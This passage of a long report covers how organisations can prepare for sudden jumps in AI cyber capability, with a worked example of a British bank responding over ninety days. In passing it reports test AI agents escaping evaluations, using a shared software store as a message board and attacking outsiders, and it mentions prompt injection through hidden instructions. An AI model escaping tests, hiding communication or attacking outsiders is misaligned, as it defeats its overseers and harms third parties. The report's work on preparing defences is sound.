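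Under the draft, firms should also have clear authority for decisions during an incident, even when information is incomplete or changing. A&O Shearman's lawyers, who say they have seen attacks by AI agents in recent live incidents, explain that this is difficult because stopping an attacker may mean disconnecting a system that customers rely on. If the bank in the earlier example disconnects card payments and cannot restore them within 12 hours, it will exceed a limit that its own board approved. A manager on duty at three in the morning may hesitate to disconnect them. The lawyers advise firms to settle in advance who can authorise such a step, how quickly they can decide outside office hours and when to tell the board. Before its agents escaped, OpenAI had not made clear who had the equivalent authority.

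Senior managers also have a personal reason to prepare, because British regulators can hold them responsible for failing to take reasonable steps. In one earlier case, the PRA found that a manager had fallen short by relying on a supplier's assurances that were partly statements of intent. The regulators say they judge such decisions by the circumstances at the time. A&O Shearman therefore advises managers to keep records of what they knew, what they questioned and why they acted. Such records would improve accountability, but keeping them during a fast attack takes up the time of the people trying to stop it.

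The regulators kept the main guidance technology-neutral and put their advice on AI in a separate paper of "effective practices", which they plan to update periodically. This avoids the American problem of a rulebook that leaves out the newest systems, because the general duties apply to any cyber threat and the details can change without another consultation. But the AI paper sets no supervisory expectations, so firms can treat the most specific advice as optional. The consultation on the main guidance runs until 26 February 2027, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* (2026). If another capability jump comes before then, firms will have only a draft to work from.

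## What a readiness process needs before the model arrives

The failures in the earlier cases suggest eight things an organisation can put in place before the next capability jump. The order in the table matters, because a system has to be listed before a committee can disconnect it, and someone needs the authority to act on a trigger before it is useful. Nobody has tested the eight together. The evidence is strongest for the inventory, which helped organisations find Log4j, and for giving real authority to the people in charge of risk, which was associated with smaller bank losses in 2008.

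| Part | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Inventory of systems, suppliers and AI uses | Many defenders did not know where they used Log4j. |
| Register entries for capability jumps | Officials without groundwork attend to whatever they happen to notice. |
| Small committee with written authority | OpenAI had not made clear who could stop a cyber test. |
| Triggers based on capability | Anthropic had no written cyber threshold when Mythos Preview appeared. |
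| Authorisation tiers | New York's list of restricted websites could only block ChatGPT or allow it. |
| The organisation's own test tasks | Australian boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. |
| Contracts and fallbacks | Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 on a Friday evening without notice. |
| Exercises and lapse dates | The emergencies Anthropic had promised to rehearse did not include a model attacking outsiders during a test. |

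### An inventory that people use

It makes sense to start with the services whose loss would do the most harm. The hospital in the earlier example would begin with patient records, prescriptions and scanners, then list the systems, suppliers and software components that each one depends on.

The OCC's November 2026 framework for bank examiners describes a similar inventory for AI. According to a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the inventory would link each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements (what takes over if the system stops). The permissions may matter most in an emergency because they limit how much damage an AI agent can do.

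An organization can easily miss AI that it never decided to buy. A supplier may add an AI feature to a product that a hospital has used for years. Many software companies also build on a model that another company runs, so a bank may depend on an AI provider with which it has no contract, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. The inventory needs to list each product's underlying model, because three products from three suppliers may all use the same one and fail on the same day.

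A simple way to test an inventory is to pick a component at random, such as PHP, and time how long staff take to find every system that contains it and the person responsible for each. If the search takes two days, the inventory will be of little use against a flaw that attackers exploit within hours. An inventory is more likely to stay accurate if staff also use it for everyday repairs and purchases, because they will notice mistakes.

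### A register entry for a capability jump

Most register entries describe an event, such as a flood. An entry for a capability jump describes a change in what attackers, or the organisation's own AI tools, can do. This is how the hospital might write one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A new AI model lets attackers with little skill find flaws in hospital software and combine them into a full attack. |
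| Consequence | Attackers steal or lock patient records. Doctors cannot see prescriptions, and the hospital cancels operations. |
| Owner | Director of clinical systems; deputy, head of network security |
| Rating | Severe harm; no score for likelihood, because nobody can estimate it reliably |
| Current controls | Separate networks for scanners and records; weekly software repairs; offline backups, which staff restore in a test every quarter |
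| Triggers | A government evaluator reports that a model has completed a simulated attack on a network with active defenders, or that an open-weight model has completed one on an undefended network. |
| First actions | Within 4 hours, the owner tells the committee's duty member. Within 1 day, staff list the internet-facing systems that they could not repair within 48 hours of learning of a flaw. Within 2 days, the committee decides which of these to disconnect or shield. |
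| Lapse date | Six months after approval, unless the committee renews the entry |

The trigger in the earlier example, a full simulated attack on a company network, can no longer signal a new jump because Mythos Preview and later models have already completed such an attack. In December, even AISI's hardened range had no team responding to the attack, so a model that beat active defenders would show a new capability. The open-weight condition matters because attackers can run an open-weight model unobserved.

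### Responses that serve many scenarios

Leaving out the likelihood score goes against normal practice. Planners usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for the ones at the top, an approach Mengesha and colleagues call "predict-then-act". An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which occurred with COVID-19. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also excludes emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead, or that assessors expect less than once in 100,000 years. A sudden gain in AI capability could easily fall outside those limits.

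Capability-based planning starts from what an organisation must be able to do, whichever event occurs. ("Capability" here means an ability to respond, rather than something a model can do.) Defence planners and emergency agencies already use it. Mengesha and colleagues adapt it to AI in four steps:

1. Planners choose a few yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and write a scenario for every combination. Three features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios for each type of threat. They look for variety and do not try to pick the likeliest events.
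2. They list possible responses, each as an action and its target, such as "disconnect a server".
3. For each response in each scenario, they ask whether it applies, whether staff could carry it out in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. They apply a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a response applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

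Suppose the hospital considers four scenarios: criminals exploit a new software flaw, a supplier withdraws a model, an AI agent alters records wrongly, and an employee gives patient data to an unapproved chatbot. Reaching someone with authority within an hour would help in all four. Running the service by hand for a day would help in the first three. A product that detects AI-written attack code would help only in the first. Under the no-regret rule, the hospital should arrange the telephone rota and the paper forms before it buys the product.

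A different scoring rule can change the ranking of responses. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only responses able to stop a crisis outright, containing a deployed system scored highest, in 32% of scenarios. That figure comes from very few ratings, but it suggests that an organisation needs at least one way to physically stop a system as well as good coordination.

Planners using this method still have to guess which features will matter, and a planner in 2015 might not have thought to ask whether people without symptoms could spread a disease. General responses also have limits, since a telephone rota cannot replace a vaccine or a software fix.

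### A committee that can act between meetings

The hospital's committee might have five members: the medical director, the heads of security and IT operations, a lawyer and a finance director. The board should give them written authority to restrict any use of AI, disconnect systems and spend up to a stated sum without further approval.

The quorum, the smallest number of members who can make a valid decision, affects how quickly the committee can act. Suppose each of five members is reachable at short notice 70% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must take part, the committee can act at once only 17% of the time. A quorum of three raises this to 84%, and giving every member an equally reachable deputy raises it to over 99%. In practice, people tend to be away at the same time. The Log4j flaw became public on 9 December and repairs continued past Christmas, with the last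 that month released on the 28th, so the deputies should not all take the same holidays.

Some decisions cannot wait even for three people. A duty member should be able to take reversible steps, such as suspending an AI tool, and should report them to the full committee within a day or two. An on-call engineer needs similar permission to disconnect a server under attack.

Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. OpenAI's staff let the July evaluations resume once they had repaired the software store, although the agents that had exploited it were still dangerous. If a second person who did not make the repair must approve the restart, someone has to ask whether the cause of the problem is gone.

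### Triggers that do not name a product

A rule about Mythos Preview would not have covered GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber abilities. A better rule specifies what a model must be able to do to trigger it, who must have observed that ability, what the organisation will then do and how soon. Naming the observer helps because people who disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed may fail to act together, as Mengesha and colleagues warn. The hospital avoids most of that disagreement by deciding beforehand to accept a finding from AISI or a similar evaluator.

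A readiness process also needs a rule for when the evidence is unclear. The rule can err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A credible but unconfirmed report could then be enough to convene the committee, though perhaps not to disconnect patient records.

No list of triggers will be complete, so the hospital also needs a general trigger. Any system owner could call the duty member after seeing something that makes a register entry wrong or could cause serious harm before the next meeting. The duty member must then decide within an hour whether to act, and record why. Under this rule, an engineer who saw test agents using a software store as a message board would not have had to decide whether it was a safety or security incident.

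A general trigger will produce false alarms. If staff raise 20 a year and each occupies three people for an hour, they will use 60 hours of staff time. That seems acceptable, but an organisation that monitors thousands of agents could get far more false alarms, and would then need a separate team to sort the alarms first.

### Authorisation by consequence

The OCC's framework, published as Bulletin 2026-54, offers a way of deciding how much scrutiny each use of AI needs. According to Arnold & Porter's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), its organising principle is that controls should become more intense as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The OCC groups 16 topics for examiners under six headings,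 which it calls pillars:

- Purpose: what may the system do?
- Risk: what happens if its output or action is wrong?
- Control: what prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions?
- Oversight: who monitors the system, and who is accountable for it?
- Resilience: can the bank detect a failure, contain it, recover and put right the harm?
- Assurance: what evidence is there that the controls still work?

The framework also sets out four illustrative tiers. In Tier 4, the lowest, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In Tier 1, it has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) gives payment bots that act on their own and instant credit decisions as examples of the top tier. The OCC does not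 prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier, so an organisation that borrows the method must write its own. The hospital's version might look like this:

| Tier | Type of use | Example | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A person controls the tool, which sees no sensitive data. | Drafting a staff notice | Head of department |
| 3 | A person controls the tool, which sees sensitive data. | Summarising a patient's notes for a doctor | System owner, after testing |
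| 2 | The tool acts alone, and staff can easily undo its actions. | Rebooking missed appointments | Committee |
| 1 | The tool acts alone, and a mistake could do serious or lasting harm. | Changing a prescription | Committee, after an independent review; it may refuse |

The top two tiers differ in whether staff can reverse an error. They can correct a wrong appointment with a phone call, but they cannot always undo the effects of a wrong dose.

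An authorisation should state its limits in terms that staff can test. Mayer Brown suggests that a bank's customer service agent might be allowed to answer questions about accounts and schedule appointments, but not to waive fees or issue refunds. The OCC suggests that a bank may treat anything outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. This rule is useful because an agent that exceeds its permissions without causing harm may cause harm the next time.

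Human approval makes a high-tier use safer only if the reviewer can do the job properly. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action. Capacity is easy to check. If a hospital's agent proposes 600 changes in an eight-hour shift, one reviewer has 48 seconds for each, without a break. The hospital would have to hire more reviewers, limit the agent's speed or accept that the changes aren't properly reviewed.

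The OCC wrote the framework for examiners looking at ordinary banking and does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. The framework emphasizes consequences over technical sophistication, which suits a known tool with fixed permissions. This suits a capability jump less well, because a stronger model may use its permissions in ways nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's agents did with the shared software store. So the hospital should review a tool's tier whenever its supplier changes the underlying model, even if the task stays the same.

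### Test tasks of the organisation's own

A hospital needs to know how a new model performs on the hospital's own work, even if the supplier can show that it scores well on public tests. Staff could write 40 tasks based on invented patient records, with answers that doctors have agreed on. Some would check whether the model notices an allergy, others whether it refuses to change a prescription, and others whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a referral letter, an attack known as prompt injection.

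Staff should run the tasks on the current model first, to get a baseline for a new one, and repeat them after every significant update. The tasks should stay private, because a model trained on them may score well without being any better at the work.

A test of forty tasks can reveal a serious problem but is too small to measure a slight improvement. If the old model gets 30 right and the new one gets 34, the difference could easily be chance. If the new model misses three allergies that the old one caught, staff should look into it whatever the total score. Staff may save time by having one AI model grade another's answers, but doctors should check a sample of the grades.

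The hospital can rely on published results for what attackers' models can do, and focus on finding out how quickly its staff can repair confirmed flaws. It should not reproduce AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have all had models attack outsiders during evaluations, and a hospital is less well equipped to contain such a model.

### Contracts and fallbacks

Contracts can give an organisation early warning of changes and a way out. Commentaries on the OCC's framework by National Law Review, Greenberg Traurig and Arnold & Porter suggest that banks consider several terms:

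- advance notice of material changes to a model and of new AI features;
- prompt notice of incidents;
- the right to monitor, test, restrict or stop using the system;
- clear responsibility for errors and for customers' losses;
- limits on how the provider uses the bank's data, and a practical way to leave.

A small organisation may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large AI company. Even a large customer could not have relied on a notice clause in June, because the US directive took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. The fallback therefore matters more than the contract. It could be another company's model, an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers or a paper form. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but the hospital would have to maintain it and provide its safeguards.

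Staff need to test the fallback on real work, because a second model may need different instructions and employees who have used AI summaries for a year may have become slow at reading full notes. The inventory should also show whether the two products rely on the same underlying model, because the second can't serve as a fallback if they do.

Arnold & Porter point out that the OCC considers incorrect operation as well as loss of service. An agent may cancel the wrong appointments for hours without setting off an outage alarm. The hospital could limit the agent to 50 changes an hour, suspend it automatically if cancellations rise sharply, and give staff a switch to stop it. The hospital would also need a record of every change to restore the appointments and tell the patients.

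### Exercises and lapse dates

Exercises are the main protection against writing a fantasy document. An unannounced call at three in the morning will show whether the duty member answers and how long it takes to assemble three people. A practice disconnection will show whether the wards can work without the records system. Someone outside the committee should write the scenarios, and some should be ones that no register entry covers, since members who know the plan tend to rehearse problems they have already solved. Governments do something similar. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, faced a red team assigned to look for weaknesses.

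Rules also need expiry dates because models change quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete grows about 2.4 times in six months and almost sixfold in a year. A cyber threshold reviewed only once a year may therefore be far out of date. Six months is a reasonable life for a capability trigger or a Tier 1 permission, while a rule about who may convene the committee can last longer.

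Automatic expiry can go wrong if the committee is busy. A permission to use an AI agent can safely lapse through neglect, because the agent stops. But if the engineer's permission to disconnect a server lapses the same way, the hospital loses a defence without anyone deciding to give it up. For protective rules, the owner should get a warning a month before the rule expires, and the board should hear about any rule the committee has let lapse.

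### What the published templates offer

Organisations can start from existing templates. The broadest in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary framework for all industries that dates from January 2023, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. Its four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, roughly mean assigning responsibility, finding the risks, assessing them and acting on them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI.

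The Treasury published a much more detailed version for financial firms on 19 February 2026. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as an adaptation of NIST's framework for institutions of any size, and KPMG lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its references. More than 100 financial institutions took part in the work. The framework has 230 control objectives, which are outcomes that a firm's controls should achieve, and a reference guide of over 400 pages with examples of evidence. Mondaq expects examiners to ask where a control operates, who owns it, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. These are good questions for any organisation because answering them takes more than a written policy.

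In April the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a briefing called *The AI Vulnerability Storm: Building a Mythos-Ready Security Program*. According to one of its authors, in an account published by the training organisation SANS, several groups were at first preparing separate responses to Mythos Preview and nobody was coordinating them. Three people then put together the 30-page briefing between Friday and Sunday, with more than 60 contributors. They improvised quickly and well, but this relied on people who already knew whom to call.

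| Template | Main purpose | Best used for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Managing AI risk in any industry | A common structure and vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Running an AI management system | Roles, policies and regular reviews |
| Treasury's framework | Managing AI in financial firms | Detailed controls and the evidence for them |
| OCC's framework | Examining banks' use of AI | Tiers, limits on agents and human oversight |
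| "Mythos-ready" briefing | Defending against AI-assisted attacks | Register entries and the security programme |

The first four are mainly about AI that an organisation builds or uses. A hospital that banned every AI tool would have little use for them, but criminals could still attack it with a new model. It would need the fifth, or ordinary security guidance such as the NCSC's. Following a template also does not give anyone authority to act. A bank could document all 230 objectives and still have no one authorised to disconnect a payment system at night.

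### A version for a small organisation

Small organisations can fairly object that this is too much work and that a committee would slow them down. If recording the evidence for each of the Treasury's 230 objectives took half a day, all of them would take 115 working days. The framework gives firms at an early stage of AI adoption fewer objectives to meet. It starts with a questionnaire that places each firm at one of four stages, which Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists as initial, minimal, evolving and embedded. The Cyber Risk Institute, which helped to develop the framework, argues that firms need a scalable way to turn principles into daily controls, though it has an interest in promoting its own framework.

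A dental practice with 12 employees needs much less than even a small bank. A minimum version could fit on two pages:

- a list of the ten systems and suppliers it most depends on, with telephone numbers;
- two register entries, one for an attack on patient records and one for the loss of an AI tool;
- one decision-maker and one deputy, with written permission for the IT supplier to disconnect systems in an emergency;
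- one general trigger, which is a warning from the national cyber agency or the IT supplier about a serious new threat;
- a rule that AI tools may draft text freely, but need the decision-maker's approval before they see patient data or act on their own;
- ten test tasks, to repeat when a tool changes;
- a paper appointment book and a backup that someone has actually restored;
- an hour's exercise every six months, when the practice also renews or drops each rule.

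This might take three or four days to set up and a few hours a month to maintain. It has no committee because the owner can already reach a decision in a single telephone call, so improvising who decides takes almost no time. The practice is more likely to fail because nobody knows that its telephone system contains a vulnerable component, or because its IT supplier has 200 other clients to help on the same day. It should therefore focus on the list, the supplier's contract and the backup.

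Larger organisations gain more from a committee because they have more departments that can disagree, but they should keep it out of decisions that one person can make. Routine Tier 4 uses do not need five senior people, and neither does an urgent repair that the security team already knows how to make.

### Binding rules and open options

A more serious objection is that a rule made in advance may bind the organisation to the wrong action. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that strict government rules written now could be badly designed or drive development abroad, while leaving safety to the market would neglect risks to outsiders. They recommend that governments instead prepare to regulate by building expert institutions, flexible legal powers and access to information. For example, officials should be able to update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

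Winter and Bullock's argument depends on long lead times. If a government begins to build expertise only when the danger is obvious, it may be too late for a proportionate response. AISI's experience supports this, since its newest cyber range took five months to build. Winter and Bullock also claim that preparation would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, which is harder to accept without details. Mandatory testing, one of the measures they consider, could delay a release even if the government pays for the tests.

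Much of the hospital's process already keeps options open in this sense. An inventory, test tasks and a working fallback make later choices easier without settling them, but the triggers and lapse dates commit the hospital to doing something by a certain time.

The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates the danger of having only options, because the Commerce Department had a flexible power but no published rule for using it. Federal testers had already examined the model, so expertise alone was not enough. This weakens a possible reply from Winter and Bullock, that the department lacked the other half of their proposal, good information and a capable institution.

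Commitments have failed as well. Anthropic pledged to pause but dropped the pledge before anything had tested it, and OpenAI wrote the decisive part of its rule for Critical models only after it had a Critical model. Both companies had committed to a burdensome step of uncertain length, long before they knew the circumstances in which they would have to take it.

A short first step is much easier to commit to. Suppose disconnecting a server for an hour costs the hospital £20,000 and a successful attack would cost £2 million. If disconnecting the server reliably prevents the attack, an automatic rule pays for itself as long as more than 1% of alarms are genuine. Staff can reconnect the server once they know more. A year's ban on a whole class of AI tools is a poor candidate for an automatic rule, because its cost keeps growing and better evidence will probably arrive within weeks.

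The hospital can therefore settle in advance who decides, by when, and what happens in the meantime, while leaving the lasting decision open. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical security alarms works this way, because it makes a pause the default. It is harder to decide which steps are reversible. A doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies may do permanent harm within an hour of the records system being disconnected, even though an engineer may consider the disconnection temporary. Doctors and engineers need to agree on the list of automatic steps together, and the wards need to practise working without the system before anyone approves the list.

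## A worked example: a mid-sized bank in the first ninety days

This example follows an invented British bank with 2,500 employees and 900,000 customers. At 5 pm on a Monday, an AI developer announces a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws, and offers it at once to companies that can prove who they are. The model and the figures for both are also invented, but any advice or findings attributed to a named source are real.

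The bank already has the same standing arrangements as the hospital, including an up-to-date inventory, a register entry for a capability jump and a committee of five with a duty member.

### The first hour

A security analyst reads the announcement and calls the duty member, who this week is the head of technology operations. The only evidence is the developer's own claim, and the trigger in the register requires a finding from AISI or a similar evaluator, so it has not been met yet. But the bank's rule for unclear evidence lets the duty member convene the committee on a credible report, so she calls a meeting for 8 am.

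She also tells staff not to use the new model on the bank's code. The bank may well want to use it later, and waiting a few days does little harm. But an enthusiastic programmer could upload the code behind the payment system that evening, and the bank could not take it back. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* lists leaks of information, the provider's retention of data and the legal jurisdiction of hosted models among the NCSC's concerns about using AI to look for flaws.

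She logs the exposure and adoption decisions under separate headings, with the time and her reasons for each. The FCA suggests that firms separate observed risks and firm-specific evidence from speculation, and she marks almost everything as speculation.

### Day 1: fewer ways in

The committee discusses only exposure. Its evidence is the inventory, which lists 240 internet-facing systems, including 30 that staff could not repair within 48 hours of learning of a flaw.

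The bank follows advice that the NCSC published in May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the financial authorities had pointed firms to this advice. The NCSC expected AI to expose old weaknesses in every type of software, leading to a "patch wave", a rush of updates that organisations would have to install quickly. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* explains that security teams should start at the edge of the network and work inwards, through cloud systems to those on their own premises. If they cannot update everything, they should update external systems first, then critical security systems.

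The committee switches off 9 of the 30 systems because nobody needs them. It puts 15 behind an extra login or firewall and leaves 6 as they are because customers depend on them. It also turns on automatic updates wherever suppliers offer them, except on systems where a faulty update could stop payments. The NCSC favours updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, as Paganini reported in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (2026).

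Four of the 15 shielded systems run software that the supplier no longer supports, so they will get no patch. The NCSC advises replacing such systems or bringing them back into support. The committee treats the extra login as a stopgap and gives the owners until day 90 to do one or the other.

The committee then sets deadlines for fixing security flaws. The NCSC's earlier guidance allowed 5 days for internet-facing services and up to 14 for internal systems, according to Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC's Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024). That now looks slow. CMORG, the financial sector's resilience group, thought repair times might have to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours (A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026)). The committee chooses 48 hours for serious flaws in internet-facing systems and keeps 14 days for internal ones. If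 attackers are already using a flaw, the on-call engineer installs the update at once or disconnects the system.

The minutes list an owner and a date for each of the 30 systems. A director signs a statement accepting the risk for the six that stay online unchanged.

### Day 3: whether to use the model

The head of security asks to scan the bank's code with the new model. The duty member has already let her team test it on a retired application with 20 known flaws. The model found 17 of them, and the bank's existing tools find 9.

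The NCSC warns that finding flaws may worsen security if an organisation cannot rank and repair them. A list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to a thief. But attackers may be looking for the same flaws. The committee approves one scan because the bank has engineers ready to act on the results.

The limits draw on the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article on the tools and controls around a model. The article summarises what firms told an information-sharing forum and sets no new expectations. Firms in the forum were deciding which code and systems a model could see, and many considered it risky to connect one to a live network. The committee authorises the scan on these terms:

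- The model may read copies of the code for internet-facing and payment systems.
- It may not see customer data, passwords, fraud-detection rules or the live network.
- It works in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the developer's service.
- Four named people may start a scan.
- A layer of software sits between the model and the bank's tools, so that staff can substitute another model.

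The authorisation names the head of security as owner and lapses on day 90.

The scan covers only code that the bank wrote, and most of its software comes from suppliers. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, warned in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that there are limits to what a firm can achieve by working on its own systems. The bank's committee therefore has the purchasing team ask its ten most important suppliers how they will handle a surge of flaws. Three do not reply, and the team records that in the register.

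### Day 14: the repair queue

On day 8, AISI reports that the model has completed a simulated attack on a defended network. That meets the trigger in the register, but the committee has already taken most of the required actions. Building the isolated environment takes a week. By day 14, the scan has produced 1,200 findings.

The scan itself is cheap. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a UK government trial in which teams from nine public bodies spent £13,000 on AI use in a month and produced 407 findings, or about £32 each. Staff time is much scarcer than money, because people must check each finding before anyone changes the code.

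Suppose 30% of the bank's findings, or 360, are genuine. Staff can check 40 findings a day, and engineers can repair 15 flaws a day. Both teams work in shifts through the weekends, and engineers start on a flaw the day staff confirm it.

Checking all 1,200 reported flaws at 40 a day takes 30 days. This sends the engineers 12 genuine flaws a day when they could repair 15, so checking limits how fast flaws are repaired. If the bank checks 100 a day, checking takes 12 days, but repairing the 360 genuine flaws still takes 24 because the engineers are now the bottleneck. On the twelfth day, 180 confirmed flaws are waiting for repair. Checking 50 a day would finish the repairs on the same day, because it supplies the 15 genuine flaws a day that the engineers can repair.

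The order of the work matters more than its speed. Of the 1,200 findings, 120 concern internet-facing systems that support payments or customer accounts, where an attacker could do the most harm. At the same 30% rate, 36 of these are genuine. Checking these 120 first takes staff three days, and the 36 repairs take engineers 2.4 days. In the table, days count from the start of the queue.

| Findings checked per day | Order | All findings checked | All flaws repaired | The 36 worst repaired |
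|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | As reported | Day 30 | Day 30 | About day 30 |
| 100 | As reported | Day 12 | Day 24 | About day 24 |
| 40 | Most exploitable first | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 3 |
| 100 | Most exploitable first | Day 12 | Day 24 | Day 3 |

Figures from Digital Watch support this approach. More than 40,000 software flaws received an official identifier in 2025, while the US catalogue of exploited flaws gained about 400. The NCSC suggests Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation, which sorts flaws by questions such as whether anyone is exploiting them and how much the affected system matters.

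The model's own severity ratings would be a poor substitute, because they mark too many flaws as urgent to be much help in choosing among them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

The 30% is the least certain figure in the calculation. Anthropic reported that experts checked 1,752 serious findings from Mythos Preview and found 90.6% of them genuine. Garrity doubts that such a rate is typical, and cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who confirmed only one vulnerability among five reports. Above 37.5%, the bank's engineers would receive more than 15 genuine flaws a day and become the bottleneck even at the slower checking rate. At 90%, they would need 72 days to repair 1,080 flaws.

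The bank could also use AI to filter the findings. In the government trial, one team passed each code repository through a chain of AI agents that challenged one another's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. If such a filter removed half of the bank's false reports, staff would have 780 findings left to check and could finish in 19.5 days. But if it also threw out 5% of the genuine flaws, 18 would remain in code that everyone believed was clean. The committee decides to use a filter only if staff check a sample of the findings it rejects.

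It records the ranking rule, the reason for it and the names of the owners whose systems must wait. Checking starts on day 15, and engineers repair the 36 worst flaws by the end of day 17.

### Day 19: a route that nobody owns

On Saturday the model reports that an attacker could combine three minor flaws to reach the payment system. A supplier's tool for uploading mortgage documents accepts files it should refuse. A test server accepts whatever the tool sends without checking it, and still has an old connection to the payment system. An engineer confirms in the isolated environment that the attack works.

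The plan does not cover this case because it ranks flaws one at a time. None of the three is urgent alone, and each belongs to a different owner. The payments director wants to shut the upload tool, but the mortgage director objects that customers would miss deadlines for buying their homes. The supplier needs two weeks to write a fix, which was also the average repair time Anthropic reported for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found.

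The duty member gets four committee members on a call within 40 minutes. They realise they only have to break one link, and choose the old connection because no customer uses it. CMORG's guidance similarly advises firms to apply other protections when they cannot patch at once, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). No one is certain that the connection is unused, so they close it at 10 pm with an engineer ready to reopen it. At 2 am a treasury report fails, and the engineer runs it by hand.

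The committee improvises the solution, but it already knows who can order it. It records a temporary rule that each flaw in a chain gets the rating of the whole chain, and that the head of security is responsible for the chain. The rule expires on day 90.

### Day 23: the model disappears

On Wednesday evening the developer emails its customers that a government order has forced it to end access immediately. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in much the same way. The bank has saved the findings on its own computers, so staff can keep checking them, but they can no longer use the model to test whether each repair works.

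The head of security switches to another company's model through the software layer installed for this purpose. The model found only 14 of the 20 known flaws when her team tested it, so she also has people retest the repairs to payment systems. This takes staff away from the queue. For five days they check 32 findings a day instead of 40, which puts them 40 findings, or one day's work, behind. The bank's lawyer asks the developer to confirm in writing what happened to the code it received.

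One director suggests relaxing the deadlines set on day 1, since attackers have lost access to the model too. The committee refuses because some attackers may still know of flaws they had already found, and other developers may soon match the model. The withdrawal changes the adoption decision but barely affects the exposure decision, so the committee logs its reasons under separate headings.

### Day 30: the board's turn

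Staff have now checked 600 findings, and engineers have repaired 180 flaws. Two of the repairs caused outages, one of which stopped customers from seeing their statements for three hours. Bailey had warned that faster and more frequent patching could cause errors and disruption, even without an attack.

Slowing down would leave known flaws open for longer, while keeping the same pace will probably cause more outages. The committee lacks the authority to change how much disruption the bank accepts, so the chief risk officer takes the question to the board. CMORG advises firms to settle this trade-off in their risk appetite statements. The board accepts up to two hours of planned overnight downtime a week for urgent repairs and records its reasons in the minutes.

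The committee also considers hiring contractors to raise the checking rate to 50 findings a day. The contractors would need ten days of security vetting, by which time only 200 findings would remain. Checking those would take four days instead of five, so the committee decides against hiring them. The bank finishes the queue on day 45.

### Day 90: renew or drop

The committee reviews everything about to lapse. It lets the permission for the withdrawn model expire and approves a quarterly scan with the replacement model, under the same limits. It makes the rule about chains permanent. It also replaces the capability trigger, which the model met on day 8.

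The owners have replaced two of the four unsupported systems and brought one back into support. The fourth needs three more months, and the director responsible has to sign for the delay.

Bailey advised firms to plan for a lasting increase in the volume of flaws. If each quarterly scan produced another 360 genuine flaws, repairing them would occupy the engineers for 24 days in every 90, not counting the time needed to install suppliers' updates. The committee asks the board for six more engineers and records that other projects will run late until they arrive.

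### The same bank without standing arrangements

Now suppose the bank has the same staff and tools but no inventory, committee or agreed rules. The head of security raises the announcement at a management meeting on day 4. Managers take 10 days to agree who should join and lead a working group. The group asks for a list of internet-facing systems, which takes staff 12 days to produce. Lawyers and purchasing staff then spend 15 days reviewing the proposed scan. Setting it up takes 11 days, as before.

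| Step | With standing arrangements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| First systems disconnected or shielded | Day 1 | Day 26 |
| Decision to scan | Day 3 | Day 41 |
| Findings ready | Day 14 | Day 52 |
| The 36 worst flaws repaired | Day 17 | Day 55 |
| All flaws repaired | Day 45 | Day 82 |

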